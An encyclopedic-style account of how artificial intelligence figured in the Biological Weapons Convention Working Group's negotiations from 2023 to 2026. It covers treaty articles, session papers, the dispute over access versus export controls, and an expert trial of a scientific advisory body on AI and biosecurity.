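# Artificial intelligence in the Biological Weapons Convention Working Group, 2023 to 2026

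## The treaty, the Working Group and its documents

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the 1972 treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It entered into force on 26 March 1975 and now has 189 states parties. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes it as the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The treaty has only 15 articles and set up neither a standing organisation nor a verification system. In the 1990s governments began to negotiate a legally binding protocol to strengthen it, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Governments made a fresh start in December 2022 by creating a Working Group, open to all states parties, to recommend ways of strengthening the BWC.

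The Working Group has met in Geneva since 2023. In the same years, artificial intelligence (AI) became a common tool in biology, and delegations began to raise it in the negotiations as a danger to the treaty, a help to it, and a technology they want a share in.

### The articles that matter for AI

According to UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, the ban in Article I covers all microbial and other biological agents and toxins, "naturally or artificially created or altered", whatever their origin or method of production, if their types and quantities have no peaceful justification. Article III forbids states to transfer biological weapons or to help anyone acquire them. Article IV obliges each state to prohibit and prevent such weapons on its own territory, so any national rule on laboratories, DNA suppliers or AI developers would naturally fall under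 it. Under Article VII, states parties must assist any state party that a violation has exposed to danger.

Article X, on peaceful uses, commits states parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" and gives them the right to take part in it. Article XII provides for the Review Conference, which meets every five years to examine how the treaty is working and must take new science and technology into account.

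Much of the politics of the BWC comes from the tension between control and exchange. *Setting the scene for the substantive sessions of the BWC Working Group* (2023), a set of briefings from the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a non-governmental monitor of BWC meetings, calls Article X a key bargain in which states give up biological weapons and accept controls, and in return the controls must not hinder peaceful science. Most Western governments stress security, while governments seeking faster economic development stress access. Some of the latter hold that sanctions and refused export licences breach Article X, though more delegations reject that reading. The same dispute can easily arise over an AI model trained on biological data, since an exporter can cite Article III for withholding it and an importer can cite Article X for requesting it.

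### Why the ban covers AI-designed agents

Article I defines what is prohibited by purpose rather than by a list of germs. It bans anything relevant to the treaty unless the holder has it for a permitted purpose, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers and analysts call this the general purpose criterion. The same vial of toxin may be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) adds that the criterion extends the ban to pathogens and toxins not yet discovered, though diplomats rarely mention it by name.

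The treaty therefore already prohibits an agent designed with AI for use as a weapon, and needs no amendment to do so. Lalitha Sundaram of the University of Cambridge writes in *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* that whether anyone used AI is "immaterial" to whether the treaty applies. The states parties took the same position in 2006, when the Sixth Review Conference declared that Article I applies to all scientific and technological developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields. The United Nations' *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reprints the declaration.

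Two entries from a 2025 competition for young biosecurity researchers, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, disagree about whether the treaty's definition of a biological weapon is sufficient. *The INTENT Framework* (2025) argues that the treaty can still deal with AI-designed pathogens because it focuses on intent. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) argues that technology is outpacing the definition and leaving an "accountability vacuum". However, it concedes that the definition is broad and seeks to expand it to cover damage to infrastructure and "cyber-biothreats", so the two papers disagree less about pathogens designed with AI to cause disease than their titles suggest.

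The criterion provides no way to detect a hidden programme, no guidance on what a government should require of a company that builds biological models, and no rule on who may buy those models. If any body within the BWC is responsible for these practical questions, it is the Working Group.

### Two kinds of AI

In this setting, "AI" usually means either general-purpose language models or biological design tools. General-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots, work mainly with text and can explain a scientific paper, plan a piece of work or write computer code. Biological design tools are narrower systems trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences. They predict what a molecule will look like or do, or propose a new one with a desired property. Using AI models to propose or predict biological sequences, structures or functions is called AI-enabled biological design, and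 it has obvious uses in medicine.

The concern is that language models might help people who lack expertise and that design tools might extend what experts can do. Sundaram notes that assessments of language models have ranged from serious alarm to the view that they provide little more than an internet search would. She also reports that the US National Academies judged in March 2025 that current or near-term design tools could help to design biomolecules, including toxins, but could not make or modify whole pathogens. Part of that judgment quickly became outdated. When the Working Group's ninth session opened in August 2026, its Chair pointed to recent reports of AI being used to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Sundaram also cautions that moving from computer to laboratory requires repeated physical testing and skills that are largely hard to write down, though she adds that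 automation may erode this barrier too.

### The mandate of 2022

The Ninth Review Conference, which nearly failed, created the Working Group. Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, describe three weeks of intense debate and late-night meetings. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) attributes the conference's agreement to "consensus by deletion", in which delegates cut whatever anyone disputed, and "consensus by deferral", in which they passed the hard decisions to the new Working Group.

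The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) contains the mandate. The Working Group is to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", on seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
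- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII
- organisational, institutional and financial arrangements

AI is not on the list, so a delegation that wants to discuss it has to raise it under one of these headings, most obviously science. In its briefing for the first discussion of that topic, in August 2023, BWPP used AI to illustrate why a review must work out the implications of new technologies as well as identify them.

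The conference also decided to develop two permanent mechanisms and asked the Working Group to recommend their design. The cooperation mechanism would support peaceful cooperation under Article X, and the science advisory mechanism would review scientific developments and advise states parties on them. Negotiators have tended to treat the two as a pair, with matching provisions, because some delegations insist that they carry equal weight.

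The Working Group decides by consensus, so in practice any single delegation can block a text. The conference allotted 15 days a year for substantive meetings from 2023 to 2026, or 60 in all, and urged the Working Group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but it did not. To keep up momentum, states parties added a five-day session in February 2026, taking the days from the session planned for August.

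| Session | Dates | Chair (both of Brazil) | Substantive days used by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (organisational) | 15–16 March 2023 | Flávio Soares Damico | 0 |
| Second | 7–18 August 2023 | Damico | 10 |
| Third | 4–8 December 2023 | Damico | 15 |
| Fourth | 19–23 August 2024 | Frederico S. Duque Estrada Meyer, elected during the session | 20 |
| Fifth | 2–13 December 2024 | Meyer | 30 |
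| Sixth | 11–22 August 2025 | Meyer | 40 |
| Seventh | 8–12 December 2025 | Meyer | 45 |
| Eighth | 9–13 February 2026 | Meyer | 50 |
| Ninth | 17–21 August 2026 | Meyer | 55 |
| Tenth | 7–11 December 2026 (scheduled) | Meyer | 60 |

The annual Meeting of States Parties, which manages the programme between Review Conferences, takes place on 14–16 December, after the tenth session. The Tenth Review Conference is due in 2027.

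### Documents and colours

A working paper (symbol WP) is a numbered document in which one or more states give information or make a proposal. It commits only the states that sign it. A conference room paper (CRP) is a draft that the Chair or the secretariat circulates for negotiation. For example, BWC/WG/9/CRP.1/Rev.7 is the seventh revision of the first conference room paper of the ninth session. Delegations also read out statements, and the Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that serves the treaty, issues background papers and cost estimates. Each session ends with a procedural report, which records that the meeting took place, lists the papers it received, and contains little else.

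The most important document is the draft report, in which the Chair sets out what the whole Working Group will recommend. It developed from text by the Friends of the Chair, diplomats whom the Chair asks to each lead work on one topic. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2025), dated 1 October, already had the structure of the later versions, with one annex of measures on the seven topics and one for each of the two mechanisms. By 27 August 2026 the Chair had reissued the draft more than a dozen times.

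Since the seventh session, the drafts have been colour-coded. Green marks text that delegations have agreed in plenary, the formal meeting of all states parties. Yellow marks text they have agreed only in informal consultations. Text without colour is still open, and square brackets enclose proposals that some delegations do not accept. Parts of the same paragraph can have different statuses. In the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, a transcript from 18 August 2026, the Chair turns a paragraph green except for the words in dispute.

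Yellow text is much weaker than green. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recounts that when Meyer asked the plenary to confirm the yellow text on the first morning, a delegation objected to the first paragraph, and more objections followed. Green text is also provisional. Delegations agree to it *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later agree to the whole document, and if they do not, none of them is bound by the parts. India's delegate gave the usual formula on 21 August 2026, in a United Nations transcript: "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed." About half the draft was green at the end of the seventh session, according to CBW Events, and 93.5 per cent was green or yellow after the ninth. Neither figure measures how close the report is to adoption, because one unresolved paragraph is enough to block it. Even an adopted report would contain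 only recommendations, which the Tenth Review Conference could accept or reject.

### Framings and levels

States present AI to the Working Group in three main ways, and one statement may contain all three. In the risk framing, AI is a danger to the treaty, for example because it might make weapons easier to develop. In the benefit framing, it is a tool for health or for carrying out the treaty itself. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), fits the benefit framing because it considers AI for monitoring laboratory activity, classifying goods under export controls and handling the reports that states submit. In the access framing, a delegation argues that all states parties should be able to obtain AI tools, data or training, usually with Article X as the legal basis. The benefit and access framings are distinct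 because a government can praise AI for disease surveillance without accepting any duty to share it.

How far AI has entered the negotiation is a separate matter, with four levels:

1. Mention: a delegation names AI, typically in a list of new technologies, and leaves it there.
2. Framing: the delegation explains why AI matters to the treaty, as a risk, a benefit or a question of access.
3. Proposal: it asks the Working Group to do something about AI, or to use AI for something.
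4. Agreed words: AI appears by name in text that the plenary has accepted, which in the draft report means green text.

The fourth level needs a strict reading. Negotiators often prefer general phrases such as "emerging and converging technologies", which cover AI without naming it. Such a phrase may be enough to let a future expert body study AI, but it is not evidence that states parties agreed on anything specific to AI.

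### Gaps in the record

The public record of these meetings is incomplete. The official website has only the statements that speakers wanted posted, so a delegation may have talked about AI at length without any text appearing there. Conference room papers are not usually on the UN's main documents server. CBW Events' online catalogue, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*, gathers many of the drafts but states that it is not comprehensive.

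The daily reports of the BioWeapons Prevention Project fill part of the gap. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events writes them and takes sole responsibility for their contents. They are the fullest running account of the sessions, but Guthrie chooses what to include and could easily leave out a remark about AI on a crowded day.

Much of the bargaining takes place in private. Delegations spent most of three days of the ninth session in closed small-group meetings, and the Chair held informal consultations roughly monthly between the eighth and ninth sessions. When a phrase on technology is added to a draft or removed from one, the public documents often don't show who asked for the change. A missing reference to AI is therefore weak evidence that nobody raised it.

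The UN also publishes transcripts of the plenary meetings, with a notice that they come from automatic speech recognition and are not official records. Errors are easy to find. The United Nations (2026) transcript of the ninth session's opening gives the document CRP.1/Rev.1 as "CIRP.1/HEV.1", and the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting gives the share of agreed text as "93.1% in green and 97% in green", which cannot be right. The transcripts are good evidence that a delegation spoke on a subject but much weaker evidence of its exact words, which need checking against a posted statement or the draft itself.

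## August 2023: the first science papers

When the Ninth Review Conference gave the Working Group its science topic in December 2022, states parties decided to develop the science advisory mechanism but named no technologies or fields for it to cover (final document, paragraph 19). Earlier drafts had contained more, but according to BWPP's *Review of scientific and technological developments* (2023), negotiators kept removing details in the last week as they struggled for consensus. The decision therefore gave delegates no wording on AI to build on at the first substantive session in August 2023, though it did not prevent them from raising the subject.

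Some governments had already submitted views on science to the conference. The CBW Events catalogue lists a 12-page British report on science and technology from September 2022. Iran asked for ways to increase developing countries' access to "the new technologies and know-how" and narrow the gap with developed states parties. The request is broad enough to cover AI, though it doesn't mention any specific technology. As the conference closed, North Macedonia submitted a paper that many delegations later cited as a basis for work on the science mechanism.

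Delegates could also draw on a definition of AI in *Advances in Science and Technology in the Life Sciences*, a study published in May 2023 by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Its glossary defines AI as machines carrying out advanced tasks, such as solving problems, that people usually associate with human intelligence. It defines machine learning as the part of AI in which algorithms improve automatically as they take in data. The glossary lists both terms alongside biological ones such as CRISPR, a gene-editing tool.

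### Eight papers on science

Governments submitted 27 working papers for the 7–18 August session (UNODA 2023). About a dozen dealt with cooperation under Article X, eight with science, and most of the rest with national implementation.

| Paper | Submitted by | Subject, as given in the title |
|---|---|---|
| WP.4 | United States | Advances in science and technology, as background for discussing measures to strengthen the BWC |
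| WP.8 | United Kingdom | Examples of developments relevant to a new, structured science review |
| WP.9 | United Kingdom | Important elements for setting up a review process |
| WP.12 | Iran | Advances in biology and the urgent need to make them available to developing countries |
| WP.15 | Russia | Challenges to the BWC from synthetic biology, and practical ways to overcome them |
| WP.16 | Russia | Proposal for a Scientific Advisory Committee |
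| WP.19 | Iran | A review mechanism for science and technology |
| WP.27 | Azerbaijan, for the Non-Aligned Movement and other states | Measures on scientific and technological developments |

None of the 27 titles mentions AI or machine learning, but some of the papers may still discuss AI, since a survey of recent science could easily include it under a general title. The titles are better evidence of what each government wanted from the science topic than of what the papers cover.

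The United States and the United Kingdom both offered surveys of new science. The American paper was background for a discussion of measures, so it linked scientific change to the wider question of how to strengthen the treaty. The eight-page British survey, WP.8, presented its examples as material for a future review process, and the United Kingdom described the elements of that process in the four-page WP.9. Together, the two British papers made a case for a standing review by identifying developments that matter and describing how to keep track of them.

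Russia's WP.15 fits the risk framing most clearly, since its title presents synthetic biology as a source of challenges to the treaty's objectives. Synthetic biology is the design and construction of new biological parts, systems or organisms. AI can propose sequences for a laboratory to build, but scientists were synthesising and editing genes long before they had such tools, so a paper on synthetic biology is not necessarily about AI. In WP.16, Russia proposed a Scientific Advisory Committee to remedy the lack of scientific advice.

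Iran took the opposite starting point in WP.12. The paper's title refers to an "Urgent Need to Maximize their Availability to Developing Countries", which treats scientific advances chiefly as goods that some states have and others lack. The Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of developing countries, submitted WP.27 on science measures through Azerbaijan.

BWPP's *The BWC Working Group* (2023) reports that delegates referred most often to WP.4, WP.8 and WP.12 during the three days on scientific developments, and to WP.9, WP.16 and WP.19 on the day for the review mechanism. Iran's papers were thus among the most cited on both subjects, and the case for access was central to the science discussion from its first week.

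The session was also tense for reasons that had little to do with science, and proposals for a shared scientific body needed consensus among the same delegations. On the opening day, Russia objected when the Chair gave the floor to the European Union, an observer, before states parties had spoken. The Chair planned a 15-minute suspension, but the meeting resumed nearly two hours later. Russia also submitted WP.25, a set of questions to the United States and Ukraine about biological laboratories on Ukrainian territory. Both countries rejected the allegations during the meeting, according to SIPRI.

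### The access argument

The case Iran made in August 2023 was an old one. In 2009 the non-aligned group had proposed a mechanism for carrying out Article X, and it presented updated versions in later years. The Arms Control Association's *Science, Technology, and the Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) discussed how to strengthen the BWC without hindering scientific progress and cooperation, a question on which governments still disagreed in 2023.

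Under this argument, the exchange promised in Article X is part of what a country receives for giving up biological weapons. By that reasoning, a government that renounced them but cannot buy a fermenter, or the software to run a modern laboratory, has not received what it was promised.

Article III, by contrast, restricts transfers. BWPP's *National implementation issues* (2023) explains that states must ensure that direct and indirect transfers to any recipient go ahead only if the intended use is one the treaty permits. Intended use is hard to check because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. An exporting government therefore has to judge what the buyer will do, usually through export licences. A government that is too cautious loses little itself, but a hospital or university may go without equipment it needs.

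When governments describe a technology as dangerous, officials can more easily refuse to export it, and a poorer country with no industry of its own has no other way to get it. A developing country may therefore see a risk assessment of new technology as a first step towards restricting it, even when the assessment is accurate. Some delegations go further and call refused export licences a breach of Article X.

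The Working Group's mandate gives this position some support. States parties required that any measure be designed so that carrying it out "supports international cooperation, scientific research and economic and technological development", and said it should avoid "any negative impacts". A delegation that fears new controls can therefore object to them under the mandate as well as under Article X.

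Supporters of this view want an institution. In WP.21 Iran proposed a Cooperation Committee, a name that had already appeared in the draft protocol negotiators abandoned in 2001. BWPP reports that delegations remained far apart on whether the BWC should have a way to resolve disputes about cooperation. Importing states have a clear reason to want such a procedure, since an exporter would no longer be the only judge of its own refusals. Exporting states have an equally clear reason to resist, because they would have to defend decisions that may rest on secret intelligence.

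Iran returned to the point on 8 December 2023, arguing that the lack of a legally binding instrument "perpetuates existing monopolies and inequalities" in access to health technologies, medicines and vaccines. It thus blamed the treaty's weak institutions as well as individual export refusals.

All these statements were about science or health technology in general. Iran applied the same reasoning specifically to AI in 2024, at the 29th annual conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). It welcomed discussion of AI's risks and opportunities but insisted that the discussion cover all the treaty's provisions, including Articles X and XI, which deal with assistance against chemical weapons and with economic and technological development. A delegation could easily make the same argument in the BWC, asking that a meeting that discusses AI's dangers also discuss who gets to use it.

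### The exporting states' reply

BWPP's *International cooperation and assistance/Article X* (2023) reports that the delegations that do not consider a refused export licence a breach of Article X stress how hard it is to control goods that have peaceful uses but could also help a weapons programme. Their legal position is fairly strong. Article X provides for exchange for peaceful purposes, so it cannot require a state to supply something that it has good grounds to think will go into a weapon. Article III forbids such a transfer, so on this view a well-founded refusal implements the treaty.

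The second part of the reply is that controls need not obstruct legitimate science. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues this for DNA screening, in which manufacturers of genetic material check orders for dangerous sequences. It concludes that screening complies with the BWC because it controls access to prohibited material without hampering peaceful uses, and recommends that states parties explicitly recognise this. The reasoning works well for DNA because suppliers can inspect every order and most customers never notice the check.

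AI fits that pattern only in part. A company that runs a biological model on its own computers can screen requests much as a DNA supplier screens orders, which is the kind of light control that exporting states have in mind. A developer cannot screen the users of a model whose files anyone can download, so the practical choice is between releasing the model and withholding it. That is closer to what developing states fear.

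Exporting states also proposed ways to support developing countries. In WP.3, Australia, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a fund for cooperation projects, financed by voluntary contributions and overseen by a committee. Four more states co-sponsored a revised version. In a paper for the Meeting of States Parties that December, the United Kingdom (2023) pointed to bilateral aid, better use of the BWC's existing tools, and the Global Partnership, a group of governments that funds projects against weapons of mass destruction. These proposals would give developing countries training, laboratories and money, but no right to buy a particular technology or means of contesting a refusal.

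Delegates broadly supported some kind of new fund, but BWPP records the worry that governments might create a voluntary one and then give it very little. Guthrie noticed that the international organisations giving presentations all listed much the same major donors. A new BWC fund might simply send the same money by a different route. There was also a warning that donors had built diagnostic laboratories in poor countries to designs meant for rich ones. The same concern would apply to AI, since a biological model is of little use to an institute without the computers to run it or the staff to test its results.

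On 10 August the Friends of the Chair for cooperation suggested a possible compromise, with a committee open to all states parties, a 15-member steering group working by consensus, and a fund to which any state party could apply. No delegation endorsed the whole package. A government could presumably apply to such a fund for a project involving AI, but it would still have to find a donor.

### AI in the science debate

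The Working Group discussed science on Friday 11 August and the following Monday and Tuesday. The panel speakers came from bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), the organisation that oversees the CWC, and academies of science. None came from a company or laboratory that develops AI. Delegates used much of the question time to ask how other institutions choose subjects, appoint advisers and pay for advice.

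In August 2023, delegates discussed how advances outside the life sciences can change the risks and benefits within them. AI was the example they cited most often, according to BWPP, whose report does not name the delegations. That ranking covers only examples from outside biology, so it does not establish that AI was the leading subject of the whole debate.

Speakers said AI tools could find new and cheaper ways to develop medicines, but also to make pathogens more infectious or more resistant to treatment. A program that searches for molecules or sequences with a chosen property works in much the same way whether the property is helpful or harmful. Speakers also said AI could help detect disease earlier. Programs that recognise patterns in health data might pick out the signs of an outbreak, natural or deliberate, sooner than existing systems.

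The emphasis on cost connected AI to a wider theme of the three days, that biology was becoming easier to do. Delegates observed that many once expensive techniques had become far cheaper, so more industries were adopting biological methods and individuals could carry out their own experiments. None of the examples included trials or measurements of how much an AI tool would help someone, so they did not show how large the benefit or the danger was.

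The risk and benefit framings thus both received more than a bare mention. Delegations also raised the access framing, but applied it to science as a whole. Many delegations insisted that any scientific body examine benefits as well as risks, and the science topic's link to cooperation under Article X drew more attention than its links to national laws or verification. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs chose a similar balance for a publication it announced on 14 August, during the debate, UNODA's *New Publication! Scientific and Technological Developments* (2023), subtitled "Benefits and Risks for the BWC".

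The account of the debate gives no basis for tracing the AI examples to WP.4, WP.8 and WP.12, the papers that delegates cited most. It reports the popularity of the papers and of the examples separately, and the examples may just as well have come from speeches or from answers to the panels.

The examples led to no recorded proposal specific to AI. Apart from the review mechanism, codes of conduct for scientists received the most attention of any measure. Many delegates referred to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model for such codes endorsed in 2021 by the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. Such a code could apply as readily to a biologist who trains an AI model as to one who works at a bench, but it would have little influence on a software engineer who did not think of the work as biology. Delegates also recognised that governments need to follow scientific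 change to keep their national laws up to date, and this could eventually lead governments to make rules on AI.

The Working Group had more time than requests for the floor, so there were long pauses in the plenary, and delegates used some of the time for informal consultations. A delegation with a developed position on AI would have had time to present it. The discussion of AI probably went no further in the summer of 2023 because most governments had noticed the subject but had not yet decided what they wanted the BWC to do about it.

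### Who would decide to study AI

On 16 August the Working Group discussed the mechanism that might take up such a question. BWPP describes two models. In the first, states parties select a small panel of experts, like the CWC's Scientific Advisory Board. A panel can start work on a new issue quickly and study it in depth. In the second, experts from any state party may take part, which brings in more countries and connects the work more directly with national governments. Most delegations that expressed a preference wanted a hybrid of the two, and some described how temporary working groups within it might examine particular subjects.

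Delegates broadly agreed that the experts should act independently of their governments and include a fair balance of disciplines, regions, and men and women. The range of disciplines matters a good deal for AI, because a panel of microbiologists could judge whether a proposed virus was plausible but would need help from computer scientists to judge what a model could do and how its developer might restrict it.

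Delegations agreed less on who would choose the subjects. A body open to all states parties could set its own agenda, but some delegations preferred to leave the choice to a higher political level, either the annual Meeting of States Parties or the Review Conference. If only a Review Conference could assign topics, a technology that became important soon after one conference might wait almost five years for study. An annual meeting would shorten the delay, though a single delegation could still keep a subject off the list in a body that works by consensus.

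In the discussion of scope, many delegates wanted the mechanism to avoid duplicating the work of other international bodies. One suggestion was that it start with a general review of relevant science before turning to individual topics. Such a review would almost certainly have covered AI, given how often delegates had just mentioned it. However, BWPP's summary of these exchanges covers how to choose topics and doesn't list any technologies to examine first.

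Delegates spent less time on what the mechanism would produce and what would happen to its advice. Many told Guthrie in the corridors that they wanted results with practical effect, but they had no common view of how to get them. Speakers in the science debate had also called for advice free of politics. Guthrie responded that few decisions under the BWC are purely scientific, since most also raise economic and legal questions. For example, an expert panel might agree that a certain AI model could help to design a toxin, but governments would still have to decide whether to restrict the model and who should be allowed to have it.

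The day ended without concrete recommendations. The Friends of the Chair for science issued their own ideas as a conference room paper (CRP.5) and committed to continuing their consultations between formal sessions. According to the session's report, quoted by BWPP (2023), such papers were "without prejudice to the positions of delegations".

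## November 2023 to December 2024: a trial of scientific advice on AI, and new papers

In August 2023 most delegations that expressed a preference wanted a hybrid science advisory mechanism, with a small expert panel working alongside a body open to all states parties. Over the following winter the InterAcademy Partnership, the network of science academies that had endorsed the Tianjin guidelines, tested a hybrid mechanism, using AI as the topic. The experts it invited discussed AI and the BWC in far more detail than the Working Group did in the same period, judging by the known accounts of its debates, but they met outside the Working Group and did not represent governments.

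### A test run with AI as the subject

The InterAcademy Partnership links about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine in more than 100 countries. Its coordinator, Peter McGrath, had already given delegates two presentations at the August 2023 session, one on scientific training in the global South and one on how the academies advise policymakers (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024).

The partnership ran the trial in coordination with the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The organisers wanted to find out how an advisory body would choose its topics and experts, agree an agenda, write a report and balance openness with confidentiality. Their procedural report, the InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), explains that they picked AI because attention to machine learning had surged in 2023. They had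 planned one meeting but decided they needed two, one for the hybrid's larger group and one for its smaller group. They kept the subject broad at first so that the larger group could narrow it for the smaller one.

The larger group met online on 14 November 2023. The organisers ran the same three-hour programme twice to suit different time zones, and more than 75 experts from 40 countries took part, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention*. The agenda (InterAcademy Partnership, *Virtual Meeting on a Scientific Advisory Body*, 2023) allotted 35 minutes each to the benefits of AI for biosecurity, the risks, and the question that the next meeting should answer. Attendance was by invitation, so the event only approximated a body open to experts from any state party.

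The smaller group met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. Its 38 experts came from 32 countries and all five UN regional groups. The organisers also invited 20 online observers. McGrath chaired, and the vice-chairs and rapporteurs came from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States, Switzerland, Iran and Argentina. Jonathan Forman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, played the body's science advisor. Both meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

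Three briefings opened the Trieste meeting. Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg related AI to the treaty's norms and noted that few countries regulated it. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria described South African systems that identify pests from images and compile public health data. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham covered language models, biological design tools and laboratory automation. The experts then split into two groups, which both discussed the same four questions about how AI could help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and how it could help or harm security.

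| Field | How AI could help | How AI could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology and cooperation | Discovering medicines and vaccines; tracking shipments of materials; testing oversight systems; sharing information between richer and poorer countries | Masking illicit work; widening the gap between richer and poorer countries; spreading falsehoods that damage joint projects |
| Security | Detecting outbreaks and new pathogens; spotting suspicious purchases; summarising the reports that states submit | Designing agents that are hard to detect; finding weak points in health systems |

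### Protein design as the urgent case

The experts singled out AI-enabled protein design and synthesis as immediately relevant to the BWC. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), the technical report of the Trieste meeting, explains that tools for quickly designing protein drugs could also help someone design a highly toxic protein or a prion (a protein that causes infectious disease). The experts also thought AI might help someone redesign a known pathogen so that it could cross between species.

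A participant in the November meeting had made a similar point about toxins, saying that an ordinary laptop was enough to predict protein sequences with toxic activity, including ones unlike any known toxin. If so, a DNA supplier that checks orders only against a list of known toxins could miss some dangerous sequences. The remark appears in a summary of the morning session by Digital Watch, an online observatory of digital policy. Software generated the summary and mislabelled the meeting as a UN trade event, and Digital Watch does not guarantee its accuracy, so it can be used for the general arguments but not for exact wording.

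The Trieste experts also described several limits on these dangers. AI tools produce digital designs, and making a physical agent still requires a laboratory, production equipment and skilled staff. Protein design tools did not scale up to more complex systems such as viruses and microbes. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a weapon with AI. The experts said that certain limits might matter less over time. The limit on viruses has since weakened, as shown by the reports of AI-designed viruses that the Working Group's Chair mentioned in August 2026.

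They disagreed with the simple worry that robots doing the bench work would remove the need for skill, because someone has to program and repair the robots. Automation therefore replaces some laboratory skills with engineering skills, which may or may not be easier for a would-be attacker to obtain.

At the meeting, the experts emphasized disinformation, which they described as a "tangible challenge to biosecurity". AI could help someone write research papers with false or manipulated data, which could confuse the response to an outbreak, the search for its source and judgments about whether a state was complying with the treaty. The BWC is particularly exposed to this problem because it has no inspectors who could go and check.

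The experts also asked what a biological weapon looks like when AI has contributed to it. With a bomb or a missile, a specialist can usually tell which parts belong to the weapon. But AI is a tool that a vaccine developer and a weapons programme could both use, so finding the software in a laboratory reveals little about intent. This fits with Article I, which defines the ban by purpose, but it also makes banning particular software a poor way to implement the treaty.

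### Benefits that depend on data

The experts listed many benefits that had already come up in August 2023, including early warning of disease and faster development of medicines. They also listed some that concerned the treaty more directly. Software might screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences, help investigators trace the origin of an attack, or find patterns in purchases that suggest a hidden programme. The experts added that such monitoring probably could not determine intent, so someone would have to follow up with questions, and that it might intrude on privacy and human rights.

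They also proposed using AI to review and summarise the annual confidence-building measures, provided that states were willing to put their reports in a common digital space. In November, a participant had warned against letting chatbots prepare the reports, because that could undermine their value. The two positions are compatible, because a report builds confidence partly by requiring officials to find out what their own laboratories are doing, and they would still have to do this if AI only reviewed the finished reports.

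Another suggestion from November was that AI might help distinguish a natural outbreak from a deliberate one. This would be valuable under Article VII, because a state asking for assistance has to argue that a violation has exposed it to danger. But it would require very good data on both kinds of outbreak, and deliberate ones are rare.

Data was the weak point in most of these ideas. Participants said in November that biological data is often biased or hard to reproduce, and that its quality varies by field. Protein databases are well curated, while genomic databases are less reliable. Good data can help a model find alternative protein designs, so protein design, which the Trieste experts singled out, had comparatively reliable data to draw on. Models also find correlations without establishing causes, and they can produce false results that look the same as accurate ones. A health ministry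 that acted on such a result could easily waste effort or accuse someone wrongly.

The experts also did not settle who should have access to the data. Publishing it lets others check whether it is suitable for training a model, while restricting it protects sensitive information and makes it harder to tamper with data that important models depend on. One practical idea was for organisations to share "sandboxes", controlled settings where they could test tools and datasets and measure how accurate the predictions were.

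### Unequal access

The technical report points out an apparent contradiction in participants' answers about access. In answer to one question, they said that AI could bridge gaps between countries with different resources by helping them to generate, share and analyse information. This might also encourage more countries to take part in BWC meetings. In answer to another, they said that the spread of AI could deepen the disparity, because countries need money and expertise to get much out of it. In the first discussion, participants had considered only access to the tools, not the cost of adopting and maintaining them.

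That explanation is relevant to the argument over Article X because, if the cost of adoption is the larger obstacle, the cooperation fund the Working Group is discussing could matter as much to a poorer country as any rule on exports.

Controls on AI raised the old dispute between security and exchange again. Some people feared that too much regulation might damage biosecurity, presumably by holding back defensive research. Others might see cautious, controlled access as a limit on international cooperation and beneficial uses. The experts recorded both concerns without choosing between them. In the online meeting, one participant had called access to technology politically sensitive and advised states parties to be cautious, while another worried that AI and biotechnology were growing in developing countries with little regulation or oversight. Poorer countries may therefore want both more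 access and more regulation, which the usual contrast between Western and developing states tends to hide.

The experts suggested that a future advisory body consider codes of conduct that include fair access for all regions. They also wanted it to study how AI might support international cooperation and what resources that would take.

### Disagreements, and a report without recommendations

The experts differed most over the size of the danger. Some saw AI as a potential "game-changer" that could make biological weapons easier, faster and cheaper to create. But in November one participant had argued that most of the perceived risks were imaginary and that the current risk was low, because the gap between information and a physical agent was huge. This participant still favoured precautions, including codes of conduct and controls on data, because the technology was developing so quickly.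 The disagreement was therefore partly about how soon the danger might arise, and people on both sides could support early safeguards.

A separate objection was that governments preoccupied with AI might neglect preparations for more probable attacks. Traditional pathogens remain a threat and may offer an attacker an easier route than anything designed with AI. Because governments have limited money and attention, the objection applies even if AI is also dangerous.

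Participants also used the word "biosecurity" in different ways. In BWC meetings it usually means keeping pathogens, toxins and laboratories secure from misuse. Elsewhere it often includes disease surveillance and preparation for pandemics. Under the narrower meaning, many of the listed benefits of AI would help public health but not be central to the treaty. One suggestion in November was to start with the treaty's articles and ask what AI could do for each, such as Article VII on assistance or Article III's ban on transfers.

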